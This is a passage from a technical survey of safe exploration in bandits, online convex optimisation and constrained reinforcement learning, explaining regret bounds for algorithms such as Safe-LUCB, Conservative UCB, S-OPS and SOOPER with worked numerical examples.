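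Shrinking doesn't work for a list of distinct actions, so Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two candidate functions differ by at least $\Delta_0$ on some action that is safe from the start. The learner plays the safe action on which the candidates disagree most until only one candidate is left, and the conversion factor is at most $1/\Delta_0$.

This assumption can even let a learner cross an unsafe range. In the earlier example, discounts from 16% to 24% were unsafe but those from 25% to 30% were safe. A trial at 10% might rule out every candidate function under which 25% is unsafe, and the chain could then go straight to 25%. But if some candidates disagree about 25% and agree on everything up to 15%, $\Delta_0$ is zero and the method gives no bound.

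### From $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$

Earlier algorithms learned the safe set in a separate phase. Safe-LUCB, which Amani and colleagues published in 2019, solves a problem that is harder in one respect, because the learner sees only the loss of the action it played. The expected loss of action $x$ is $\mu^\top x$ and the constraint is $\mu^\top B x \le c$, where $B$ and $c$ are known but the vector $\mu$ is not. The learner therefore has to infer the constraint value from the losses.

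Safe-LUCB begins with random actions from a small set that is safe for every possible $\mu$. It then estimates $\mu$, computes which actions are safe for every plausible value, and plays the one with the lowest plausible loss. In an ordinary linear bandit, this lowest plausible loss never exceeds the true loss of the best action. In Safe-LUCB it can, because the best action may not yet be in the set the learner can prove safe. Amani and colleagues call the difference between these two losses the *regret of safety*.

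The length of the random phase depends on how far the best safe action lies inside the limit. Amani and colleagues call this distance the safety gap, but "slack" is clearer here because the distance concerns the unknown best action rather than a known safe one. If the slack is positive and the learner knows it, a random phase of order $\log T$ is enough to prove the best action safe. The regret of safety then disappears, and the total regret is of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. Halving the slack makes the random phase roughly four times as long.

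The slower rate of $T^{2/3}$, for zero or unknown slack, comes from balancing the two phases. After $n$ random rounds, the error in the safe set is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and in the worst case the learner loses that much in each later round. Leaving out constants, the total is

$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is of order $T^{2/3}$ when $n = T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, this gives 10,000 for the random phase and 10,000 for the rest. If the error in round $t$ were instead $1/\sqrt{t}$ throughout, the total would be only about 2,000.

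Amani and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the slack during the random phase and ends that phase early if the estimate is large enough. In their simulations, its regret was close to that of Safe-LUCB with known slack, although they did not prove a separate bound for it. Leaving out the random phase altogether led to much higher regret.

*Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) allows convex losses that change arbitrarily between rounds. Known slack is not a meaningful assumption in that setting, because the best action depends on losses that have not yet occurred. The paper's algorithm, SO-PGD, starts from a known safe action and adds small random changes to it for $T^{2/3}$ rounds. The changes are necessary because repeating one action gives information about the constraints in only one direction. A larger safety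 gap permits larger changes, which give more information.

SO-PGD then computes a set of provably safe actions once and uses that set for the rest of the run. In each later round, it moves the action in the direction that would have reduced the last loss. If the new action falls outside the set, SO-PGD replaces it with the nearest point in the set. The regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulations with two-dimensional actions, a million rounds and 10,000 rounds of exploration, the regret averaged over six runs settled at about $20\,t^{2/3}$ for linear losses and $4\,t^{2/3}$ for quadratic ones. By the end, this was an average regret per round of about 0.2 and 0.04, respectively. The actions stayed inside the true safe set, whereas a set based on the estimated constraints without a safety margin extended beyond it.

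Chaudhary and Kalathil left open whether $\sqrt{T}$ regret was possible without stronger assumptions. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024), in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, proved that this rate is achievable up to logarithmic factors, with no violations. Their result also covers linear constraints that vary randomly over time. Sridharan and Yoo reached the same rate for linear losses in the same year. Even without a safety requirement, no method can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ by more than logarithmic factors for linear bandits in the worst case. Learning the safe set therefore need not make regret grow at a faster rate in these linear problems, although it can make the constant much larger.

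### Smooth constraints

Many constraints are not linear. Researchers often model them with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Its *kernel* sets how closely the values at different actions are related, so a measurement at one action also reduces the uncertainty about similar actions.

SGP-UCB, a later algorithm by Amani and colleagues, applies the two phases of Safe-LUCB to this setting. It samples random actions from a known safe set, called the *seed set*, until it can prove the benchmark action safe. It then plays the action with the highest upper bound on reward among those it can prove safe. The length of the random phase is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the benchmark's safety margin. With $T'$ for that length, the regret is at most

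$$B\,T' + \sqrt{C\,T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T}.$$

$B$ limits the loss in one round, $C$ is a constant, and $\beta_T$ sets the width of the confidence intervals. The *information gain* $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ measurements can give about the reward function. For a finite set of actions, $\gamma_T$ grows logarithmically with $T$, so the bound is sublinear.

The guarantee needs a varied seed set. For a linear constraint with $d$ features, $d$ suitable actions are enough. A cubic polynomial in two settings needs ten, and very flexible kernels need many more. Older methods such as SafeOpt and StageOpt can start from any safe seed set, but they may never reach the best action if an unsafe region surrounds the seed set. They are also designed to find one good action rather than to limit the total loss during the search.

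Amani and colleagues compared SGP-UCB with SafeOpt and StageOpt in simulations with 100 actions, 500 rounds and 30 runs. SGP-UCB had lower regret than the other two when the seed set was large and did poorly when the seed set was small. StageOpt did comparatively well with seed sets of intermediate size. A version of SGP-UCB without the random phase had almost linear regret. The simulations ended the random phase once the safe set had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at most, instead of using the phase length from the theory.

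A different assumption removes the need for a large seed set. In *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, Losalka and Scarlett (2024) consider actions that always become riskier as one setting, $s$, increases. For example, $s$ could be the dose of one drug and $x$ the dose of another. Toxicity rises with $s$, but the benefit may peak at a moderate dose. If $s = 0$ is safe for every $x$, the safe values of $s$ for each $x$ form a single range starting at zero, so no unsafe region can separate the learner from the best safe action.

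Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, keeps track of the highest dose it can prove safe for each $x$. It discards values of $x$ that cannot contain the best action, and tries to extend the safe range only where a higher dose might be better than the best one found so far. Among the remaining candidates, it plays the one with the most uncertain benefit or toxicity. The regret is of order

$$\left(1 + \frac{L_f}{L_g}\right)\left(\beta_g\sqrt{T\gamma_g} + \beta_f\sqrt{T\gamma_f}\right),$$

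where $L_f$ is the fastest rate at which the benefit can rise with $s$ and $L_g$ is the slowest rate at which toxicity rises. The $\beta$ and $\gamma$ terms have the same meaning as before, for benefit ($f$) and toxicity ($g$).

The ratio $L_f/L_g$ plays the same role as $\kappa$ in the linear case. Suppose the toxicity estimate is uncertain by 0.1, toxicity rises by at least 0.5 per unit of dose, and benefit rises by at most 2. The highest provably safe dose can then be up to 0.2 units too low, which reduces the benefit by at most 0.4. If toxicity barely rises near the limit, even a small uncertainty about toxicity makes it unclear whether a wide range of doses is safe, and the bound becomes weak.

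In a simulated trial of two drugs over 80 rounds, M-SafeOpt chose no unsafe doses, and its average regret kept falling. SafeOpt-MC, a version of SafeOpt for separate reward and safety functions, continued to test inferior doses near the safety limit, and PredVar, a purely exploratory method, continued to test them throughout the safe range. Both identified the best dose for each $x$ well, but they gave the simulated patients worse doses in the meantime. M-SafeOpt often stopped well short of the true safety limit because it did not need to learn about doses that could not be the best.

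### Deciding which patients to test

In some problems the safe action also provides the most information. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) studies a hospital that must decide whether each arriving patient has a disease. The hospital can pay for a test that reveals the answer, or predict it from the patient's symptoms. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of wrong decisions so far must never exceed a limit $\alpha$. This limit applies to the running average, so it does not protect each patient separately.

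Testing everyone is always safe, and each test improves the hospital's model, so the safety requirement never prevents the hospital from learning. The regret is the number of tests the hospital uses beyond what an oracle would use. The oracle knows how symptoms relate to the disease and how common each set of symptoms is. It gives each patient a score and tests those whose score is close to zero, because their symptoms are the most ambiguous.

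The algorithm, SCOUT, estimates the same rule but tests a wider range of scores to allow for estimation error. It uses alternate patients to estimate the disease model and the distribution of symptoms, which keeps the two sets of data separate. Let $p$ be the share of patients the oracle tests, and let $\lambda$ measure how varied the symptoms of those patients are. With $d$ symptoms, the number of excess tests is of order

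$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,T\log(T/\delta)}{p\,\lambda}},$$

plus a constant for the early rounds. A small $p$ makes the bound worse because the hospital learns about the disease only from patients it tests.

The assumptions also limit how many tests any method can avoid. Baharav and colleagues restrict the scores to between −1 and 1 in a logistic model, so a prediction without a test is wrong at least 27% of the time, even in the clearest case. With an error limit of 5%, the oracle can therefore leave at most about 19% of patients untested. SCOUT lowers its error target at first to allow for runs of bad luck. With $\delta = 5\%$, this target stays at zero for about the first 4,500 patients, so the algorithm tests practically all of them.

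Baharav and colleagues ran simulations with two symptoms at error limits of 5% and 10%, and with eight symptoms at 10%. They simplified the algorithm by updating the model in batches and skipping one estimation step. SCOUT's error rate started far below the limit and rose towards it without exceeding it, while the number of excess tests grew sublinearly. The oracle often exceeded the limit because its rule meets the limit only in expectation.

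### When only the total violation must be small

Sridharan and Yoo show that if only the total violation has to grow slowly, the learner can play the desired action from the optimistic set without converting it. Its regret is at most $\text{Reg}_{\text{OL}}$, with no conversion factor. Some plausible function gives the action a value of at most zero, so the true value is at most the width:

$$f^*(a_t) \le w_t(a_t).$$

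The total violation is therefore at most the sum of the widths, which for linear constraints is of order $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. The argument bounds each round's excess separately, so the bound holds even if safe rounds cannot offset unsafe ones.

In the bread example, the chain would start with a 25% discount, which adds 6.25 minutes to the queue and exceeds the limit by 1.25 minutes. It would soon learn that 25% is too much, and it would not need a discount already known to be safe.

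Research on total violation has mostly considered constraints that the learner knows or that change over time. For known, fixed constraints, the first method, from 2012, had regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and total violation of order $T^{3/4}$. Later methods reduced the violation bound to a constant by 2020, with the same order of regret. When constraints vary randomly, the usual proofs assume *Slater's condition*, which requires some action to satisfy the constraints by a fixed margin. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) removes this assumption and proves expected regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and expected total violation of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. For strongly convex losses, both bounds fall to order $\log T$.

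They also prove bounds of the same order that hold with high probability. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization (2026)*, which appeared in the same month, listed this as an open problem. A bound on the expected violation gives little information about a single run. The simplest way to get a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ is to multiply the expected bound by $1/\delta$, which is 100 for a 1% failure probability. A better bound depends on $\log(1/\delta)$ instead, which is about 4.6 in the same case.

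Noise can make even the weaker requirement impossible if the constraint changes. Suppose the extra queueing time at some discount is measured as 4 minutes on half the days and 6 on the others, in random order. The true value might be 5 every day, with a measurement error of one minute, so the discount is always safe. Or the measurements might be exact, and the discount exceeds the limit by a minute on half the days. The chain can't tell these cases apart. If it keeps the discount, the excesses may grow linearly, and if it drops the discount, its regret may grow linearly. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* proves that no algorithm can keep both the total excess and the regret sublinear in expectation when the distribution of the noise may vary. If days below the limit can offset days above it, the learner can still control the total. The bound of Sridharan and Yoo holds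 despite noise because their constraint function is fixed, so repeated measurements average out the noise.

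## Falling back on a known safe policy and what it costs

A decision maker who can learn about a policy only by deploying it can protect itself by deploying the reference policy unless its safety margin is large enough to cover the risk of trying something new. InvEvolve also keeps the reference when a search fails, but replay still gives it data on other policies. Without replay, the decision maker may learn nothing about the alternatives during a period on the reference, and it loses the difference in value between the reference and the best safe policy.

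Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, split the regret accordingly. Suppose the decision maker explores in $m$ periods and plays the reference in the other $n$, and the reference is never worse than the best policy by more than $\Delta$. Then

$$R_T \ \le\ R_{\text{explore}}(m) + n\Delta.$$

The first term is the shortfall of an ordinary learning algorithm over $m$ periods. The second is the shortfall from falling back on the reference policy, so the shortfall added by the safety requirement depends mainly on how large $n$ becomes.

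### Earning and spending a budget

The web company of Wu and colleagues must at every point have earned at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what its default page would have earned. Suppose the default page earns $\mu_0$ per period on average, and the company could also show $K$ other layouts, whose averages lie somewhere between 0 and 1. If $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average for the layout shown in period $s$, the company's *budget* after $t$ periods is

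$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t,$$

and the requirement is that $Z_t$ never becomes negative.

Each period on the default page adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget, which is 0.05 when $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\mu_0 = 0.5$. A layout that earns nothing uses up 0.45, so one such trial requires nine periods on the default page. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it requires 99. A layout that earns more than $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ adds to the budget, even if it earns slightly less than the default.

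The company doesn't know the layouts' averages, so it can't calculate $Z_t$. Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, uses a lower bound instead. In each period it finds the layout with the highest upper confidence bound. It then uses the lower confidence bounds of all the layouts shown so far to calculate the lowest plausible budget after showing that layout. The company shows the layout if the result is zero or more, and the default page otherwise.

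### Deriving the extra regret

Kazerouni and colleagues and several later papers limit the number of default periods with an argument that is easy to give in outline. Let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between the best layout's average and the default's. Suppose that over $m$ exploring periods, the losses from learning and the uncertainty about past earnings together come to at most $c\sqrt{m}$. The company can then prove that these periods earned at least $m(\mu_0 + \Delta_0) - c\sqrt{m}$. The constraint required only $(1-\alpha)\mu_0\,m$ from them, so they have used up at most

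$$c\sqrt{m} - (\Delta_0 + \alpha\mu_0)\,m \ \le\ \frac{c^2}{4(\Delta_0 + \alpha\mu_0)}$$

of the budget. The left side rises at first and then falls, because the exploring periods earn more than the constraint requires once the company has learned which layouts are good.

The company returns to the default only when the $n$ default periods so far, which have added $\alpha\mu_0 n$, can't cover this amount and one more trial. Leaving out that last trial,

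$$n \ \le\ \frac{c^2}{4\alpha\mu_0(\Delta_0 + \alpha\mu_0)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\Delta_0 \ \le\ \frac{c^2}{4\alpha\mu_0}.$$

For $K$ layouts, $c^2$ is proportional to $K$ up to logarithms, so the extra regret is of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$. The quality of the default hardly matters in this worst case. A poor default costs more per period, but the company needs it less often because good layouts refill the budget faster. Wu and colleagues reach the same order by limiting how much budget each layout can use, and their total regret is of order

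$$\sqrt{KT} + \frac{K}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

again up to logarithms.

The paper compares this with a simpler method, BudgetFirst, which shows the default page until the budget can cover the worst possible losses from learning, then starts to explore. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}/(\alpha\mu_0)$, so the constraint multiplies the regret instead of adding to it. The table compares the two methods for ten layouts, $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and 10,000 periods, leaving out constants and logarithms. On this scale, an algorithm with no constraint would have a regret of 316.

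| | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Budget added by one default period | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Default periods that pay for one worthless trial | 9 | 99 |
| Extra regret, $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ | 200 | 2,000 |
| Total for Conservative UCB | 516 | 2,316 |
| Total for BudgetFirst | 6,325 | 63,246 |

At $\alpha = 0.01$, BudgetFirst would still be building up its budget when the 10,000 periods ended. Over a million periods, Conservative UCB has 6% more regret than the unconstrained algorithm at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 63% more at $\alpha = 0.01$.

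The omitted constants are large, so the bound on regret from default periods is useful only over long horizons. With the proof's constants, the tighter of the paper's two confidence radii and a failure probability of 5%, the bound falls below the largest possible regret from never exploring after about 60,000 periods at $\alpha = 0.1$ and about 600,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$. The algorithm does better than its bound in simulations. With a default of 0.5, one layout at 0.6 and three at 0.4, its average regret at $\alpha = 0.1$ eventually came close to that of the same method without a constraint.

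No method can avoid the extra term. Wu and colleagues prove that, if the horizon is long enough relative to $K/\alpha$, any method that meets the requirement has an expected regret on some problem of at least

$$\max\left\{ \frac{K}{51.5\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \frac{\sqrt{KT}}{7.2} \right\}.$$

This lower bound matches the upper bound up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Its proof uses the requirement only in expectation at the end of the horizon, so checking the company's revenue less often would not improve the shortfall's growth rate. Less frequent checks can still help in practice. In the simulations, a method that had to comply only in the last period did very well because it explored early, but it broke the constraint while doing so.

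### Other versions of the running total

If the company also has to estimate the default's average reward, one constant in the bound of Wu and colleagues rises from 6 to 7. Rewards that change arbitrarily between periods are much harder to handle. For a default with a fixed reward, their extra term becomes $K/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, which is 4,000 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 400,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$. They leave open whether a better method or proof could reduce it.

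In the stable case, the extra regret need not grow with the horizon. The bound of Wu and colleagues contains a factor of $\log T$, but Kazerouni and colleagues limit the number of reference periods by a constant when rewards are linear in known features. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, Du, Wang and Huang (2021) bound the extra regret by a constant under a stricter constraint, which applies to the rewards the learner actually receives rather than to their averages. Their method works with any standard bandit algorithm. Before each trial, it checks that the learner would still meet the constraint if the trial earned nothing. The constraint therefore holds with certainty, which would suit a start-up that must earn enough to service a debt. The guarantee requires a default whose reward is known and constant, or at least never falls below a known positive level.

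*Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) drops the assumption of linear rewards. In each period the learner sees a description of every action, and its total cost must stay below $1+\alpha$ times the reference's. A regression model, such as a neural network, predicts the cost of each action. The algorithm, C-SquareCB, draws an action at random, with higher probabilities for actions with lower predicted costs. It plays that action if the predicted costs so far, plus an allowance for the model's errors, are within the limit. Otherwise it plays the reference.

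With a neural network, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT} + K/\alpha$, up to logarithms. A second algorithm, C-FastCB, replaces $T$ in the first term with $L^*$, the total loss of the best policy. If the best policy incurs a loss of 0.01 per period, the first term becomes ten times smaller.

The $K/\alpha$ in these bounds hides two properties of the reference. In full, the term is proportional to

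$$\frac{K}{\alpha y\,(\Delta_{\min} + \alpha y)},$$

where $y$ is the lowest cost the reference ever has in a period and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest difference between its cost and the best action's. If the reference sometimes picks the best action, $\Delta_{\min}$ is zero and the term grows like $1/\alpha^2$.

This was the case in the experiments of Deb and colleagues, which turned classification datasets into bandit problems. The right class cost 0.01, a wrong one cost 1, and the reference always chose the same class. With $y = 0.01$, $\Delta_{\min} = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the term is a million times $K$, so the theory gives no useful guarantee over the 5,000 periods of each run. The algorithms still met the constraint, and on six datasets they had lower regret than the linear method of Kazerouni and colleagues. But a reference that ignores its input is easy to beat, so the results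 may not carry over to companies whose current policy is already good.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measures how much regret the safety constraint adds for a learner that sees only which of two items a user prefers. In one experiment, the safe algorithm had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart, and always playing the reference had 3.5 times the regret of the safe algorithm. In another, the two factors were 2.69 and 2.47, and the unconstrained algorithm was below the required level for about the first 190 periods.

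### When the fraction must hold in every period

A running total lets the company save up for a risky trial. If each period must by itself reach the fraction $1-\alpha$, savings are useless and the learner can take only small risks. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, study this requirement for actions that are vectors with linear rewards. Their learner explores by moving slightly away from the reference action $x_b$:

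$$x = (1-\rho)\,x_b + \rho\,\zeta.$$

Here $\zeta$ is a random unit vector, whose reward can be anywhere from $-S$ to $S$. If the reference has reward $r$, the change lowers the reward by at most $\rho(r + S)$, and this must not exceed $\alpha r$. The safe weight $\rho$ is therefore proportional to $\alpha$.

In one simulation, the reference earned 0.5 and $\alpha$ was 0.2, so the floor was 0.4. The exploratory actions earned about 0.475 on average, which corresponds to a weight of 5%. As its estimates improved, the learner switched to better actions, and its expected reward stayed above the floor in all 3,000 rounds shown.

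The learner leaves the neighbourhood of the reference once some action is provably safe and the data cover every direction well enough to ensure that the best action is provably safe too. The best action can always be proved safe eventually, because it is at least as good as the reference and so lies at least $\alpha r$ above the floor. This is an advantage over problems with a separate safety limit, where the best action may lie exactly on the limit.

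The number of rounds near the reference grows like $\log T$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ in an earlier analysis. The total regret of one version is of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$, as it would be without the constraint. But the bound on the number of rounds near the reference contains a factor of up to $1/\alpha^4$. One factor of $1/\alpha^2$ arises because smaller random changes give less information. The other arises if the reference may be nearly optimal, because the best action may then be only slightly above the floor, and proving it safe requires greater precision. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 could therefore multiply the bound by 10,000.

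With separate options such as page layouts, a learner can't move slightly away from the reference, but it can randomise. If it shows the default page 90% of the time and a random other layout otherwise, its expected reward is at least 90% of the default's. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, describe this as common practice and show that it can waste data when the current policy already randomises. In their example, the current policy chooses three actions with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and the new policy must keep at least 80% of its expected reward whatever the actions are worth. Mixing in as much uniform exploration as this constraint allows gives 20.5%, 31.5% and 48%. Their method instead reduces each original probability by a fifth and gives the freed probability to the least-used actions, which produces 26%, 26% and 48%.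 This meets the same constraint and yields about 27% more data on the least-used action.

### Why "never worse than the reference" blocks exploration

If $\alpha$ is zero, a default period adds nothing to the budget and the safe weight $\rho$ is zero. An untested layout might be worse than the default, so the pessimistic set contains only the default. Showing the default reveals nothing about the other layouts, so the company shows it forever and loses $\Delta_0$ in every period.

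A very small positive $\alpha$ is almost as restrictive. Wu and colleagues point out that if $\alpha$ is of order $1/T$, the budget for the whole horizon does not grow with $T$. With $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1/10{,}000$, showing the default page for 10,000 periods adds a total of 0.5 to the budget, enough for a single trial of a layout that might earn nothing.

The grocery chain's owners set $\alpha$ to zero when they ruled out any month worse than today's rule. The chain can still improve because it can use replay to prove a rule better before any shop adopts it. Wu and colleagues report a similar result from earlier research, where a learner that sees the rewards of all options after every round can keep its total loss relative to a default below a constant, with almost no increase in regret against the best option.

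Information can also come from past experiments or from the reference policy itself. A policy that already shows every layout to some visitors produces data on all of them. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) uses such a reference and allows a total expected loss against it that grows only logarithmically with the horizon. It also cites a 2025 result that allows only a constant loss, with regret close to $\sqrt{T}$ when rewards vary arbitrarily.

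Exploration is also possible when safety is measured by something other than reward, if the reference policy is strictly within the safety limit. The gap between that policy's safety level and the limit then serves the same purpose as $\alpha$.

### One policy for a whole episode

A *Markov decision process* describes a system whose next state depends only on its current state and the action taken. A policy chooses an action in each state, and an *episode* is one run of the system from a starting state.

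Returning to the reference policy works less well in the middle of a long run than between separate choices. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the learner may have reached a state the reference policy would never have reached, so switching back may not immediately restore that policy's usual performance. The paper therefore says it is impossible to ensure that the learner never does worse than the reference policy at any time. If the system resets every episode, the learner can instead make one deployment decision per episode.

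*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) studies episodes in which every step has a loss and one or more safety costs. The losses may change arbitrarily between episodes, while the costs are drawn from a fixed distribution. In every episode, the learner's policy must keep each expected total cost within its limit. The benchmark is the fixed policy with the lowest total loss in hindsight among those that meet the limits. The learner starts with a reference policy whose expected costs are known and strictly below the limits.

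In each episode, their algorithm S-OPS picks a promising candidate from the policies that could still be safe. It then computes $w$, the highest plausible expected cost of the candidate. Let $h$ be the limit and $b$ the cost of the reference. If $w$ is above $h$, the algorithm runs the reference with probability

$$\lambda = \frac{w-h}{w-b}$$

and the candidate otherwise. The expected cost is then at most $\lambda b + (1-\lambda)w = h$. With several constraints, the algorithm uses the largest $\lambda$ that any of them requires.

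Suppose the limit on average cost is 5 and the reference policy's cost is 3. A candidate whose cost is estimated to be at most 11 can run in a quarter of episodes. Once data lower that upper estimate to 7, it can run in half of them, and at 5 it can run in all of them. If the reference policy's cost were 4.8, the candidate could initially run in only about 3% of episodes.

The limit applies to the expected cost before the algorithm randomly picks which policy to run. In episodes where the candidate runs, the expected cost may be 11. This may be acceptable for an advertising budget, but it would be hard to defend in a medical trial, where each patient gets either the reference treatment or the candidate.

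Stradi and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt{T}/\min\{d, d^2\}$, where $d$ is the reference policy's safety margin, and a lower bound of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho$, where $\rho$ here is the largest margin that any policy achieves. For the case when no safe policy is known at the start, they give an algorithm that finds one while keeping the total violation below a constant.

### Searching for a safer reference

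The two bounds of Stradi and colleagues can differ greatly because the known reference policy may have a much smaller margin than the safest policy. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) closes this gap in two steps.

They first show that S-OPS is better than its original bound. Rearranging the formula for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda\,(h-b) = (1-\lambda)(w-h).$$

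The right side is the candidate's possible excess over the limit, multiplied by the probability that the candidate runs. Each run reduces the uncertainty behind that excess, so the right side adds up to at most order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes. Since $h-b$ on the left side is at least $d$, the expected number of episodes on the reference is of order $\sqrt{T}/d$. The original proof left out the probability on the right and used only that probability's lower bound, a multiple of $d$, which introduced another factor of $1/d$.

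The second step is a new algorithm, MA-OPS, which looks for a reference with a larger margin before it tries to reduce losses:

1. Find the policy with the largest margin under the most favourable plausible costs and system behaviour. This gives an upper estimate of $\rho$.
2. Calculate the same policy's margin under the least favourable plausible assumptions.
3. If this lower figure is at least half the upper estimate, stop and make the policy the new reference. If the original reference already has half the upper estimate, keep it.
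4. Otherwise, mix the policy with the original reference by the rule above until it has run once, add the new data, and repeat.

Every episode of the search is safe, and the final reference has a margin of at least $\rho/2$. The search takes about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes, after which S-OPS runs with the new reference. The total regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho}.$$

Suppose the known reference has a margin of 0.01, the largest possible margin is 0.1, and there are a million episodes. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the system, the original bound for S-OPS is 10 million, which is more than the number of episodes. The improved bound is 100,000, and the bound for MA-OPS is 11,000, including 1,000 from the search. With MA-OPS, a weak initial reference therefore adds to the regret once instead of multiplying it for the rest of the horizon.

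Zuo and Stradi prove that any safe method must have regret of this order on some problem. For the first term, they consider an action with low losses whose cost is either exactly at the limit or above it by about $1/\sqrt{T}$. The learner can't reliably distinguish the two cases using data from $T$ episodes. To be safe in the second case, it must play other actions with probability about $1/(\rho\sqrt{T})$ in every episode, which adds unnecessary regret in the first.

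For the second term, two actions have low losses, and the learner doesn't know which one is safe. A policy that is safe either way can choose them with a total probability of only about $d/\rho$. Each observation gives information of order $\rho^2$, so an episode yields about $d\rho$, and the learner needs about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes to tell the actions apart.

### Handing over control during an episode

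S-OPS chooses between the reference and the candidate before an episode starts. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the learner switch policies during the episode, so it can try a risky policy for as long as it can still finish safely. Their reference is a *safe prior*, a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data.

Before each step, Wendl and colleagues' algorithm SOOPER adds the cost of the episode so far to the worst plausible future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy. If the sum is below the limit, SOOPER takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the prior policy's action. For example, with a limit of 25 and a cost so far of 12, it would accept an action with a worst plausible future cost of 10 but not one with 15. The actual calculation gives later costs less weight. Wendl and colleagues prove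 that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode.

The learner improves its policy in a model of the system built from past episodes. A simulated run ends when the prior would take over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would still earn. It therefore tries to avoid a takeover only if it can do better than the prior. A bonus for visiting uncertain parts of the model encourages it to gather data that will later prove more actions safe.

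The proof splits each episode's regret into two parts:

- The loss from learning is the difference between the learner's policy and the best policy in the simulated problem.
- The loss from the prior is what the truly optimal policy would lose if it had to follow the same switching rule.

The optimal policy is safe, so the learner switches from it to the prior policy only when its cost estimates are too pessimistic. As the model improves, these switches become rarer and the loss they cause shrinks. In conservative bandits, by comparison, the learner returns to the reference policy when it can't prove that its accumulated reward would offset the possible loss from another trial.

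Over $N$ episodes, the total regret is of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ is the information gain for the system's behaviour. The bound is sublinear only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. This growth condition holds for very smooth systems, where $\Gamma$ grows logarithmically, but may fail for rougher ones. The proof also assumes that, from any state, the prior's expected future cost is no higher than the optimal policy's. A prior trained in a simulator might not meet this assumption in states it rarely visited.

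Wendl and colleagues trained priors on altered versions of five simulated control tasks, then let SOOPER learn on the originals. SOOPER stayed within the safety limits on all five tasks and did at least as well on each as every other method that met the limits. It also stayed within the limits when the prior came from a fixed set of two million recorded steps, and on a task where the learner received only camera images.

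SOOPER also ran on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, it ended with about twice the prior's reward and met the safety constraint throughout training. The practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, which doesn't guarantee the valid error limits that the proof requires. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the safety record, which is evidence only about the tasks tested.

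## When every safe rule must fall steadily behind

Learners who can't replay a policy can still achieve sublinear regret if safe deployments give them information about better policies. In some problems, safe deployments give no such information, too little of it, or none until after the learner has had to decide. Regret can then grow in proportion to the horizon under every safe rule.

### A safe set that cannot grow

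Suppose again that bread discounts from 16% to 24% are unsafe but 25% is safe. A 15% discount earns a shop \$15 a day and a 25% discount earns \$25. After enough trials, the grocery chain knows the exact effect of every discount up to 15%. But if the results fit two accounts of how customers behave, and a 25% discount is unsafe under one of them, more trials of the small discounts can't show which account is right. Any discount the chain offers has to be safe under both, so it never offers 25%, and its shortfall is at least \$10 a day, or \$3,650 after a year.

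Sridharan and Yoo prove a general version of this. Let $f^*$ be the true constraint function, and let $P^*$ be a set of actions with these properties:

- Every action in $P^*$ is safe.
- For every action outside $P^*$, some candidate function agrees with $f^*$ on all of $P^*$ but makes that action unsafe.
- The best action in $P^*$ is worse than the best safe action by at least $c$.

Then every algorithm that must be safe in each round has

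$$R_T \ \ge\ cT.$$

The proof assumes the learner knows all of $P^*$ and the exact constraint value of every action in it, which is more than it could ever find out. The learner still can't prove any other action safe, so it stays in $P^*$ and loses at least $c$ per round. Allowing a failure probability $\delta$ hardly changes this. For any given action outside $P^*$, the feedback from $P^*$ is the same under $f^*$ and under the function that makes the action unsafe, so the learner can move directly from $P^*$ to that action with probability at most $\delta$.

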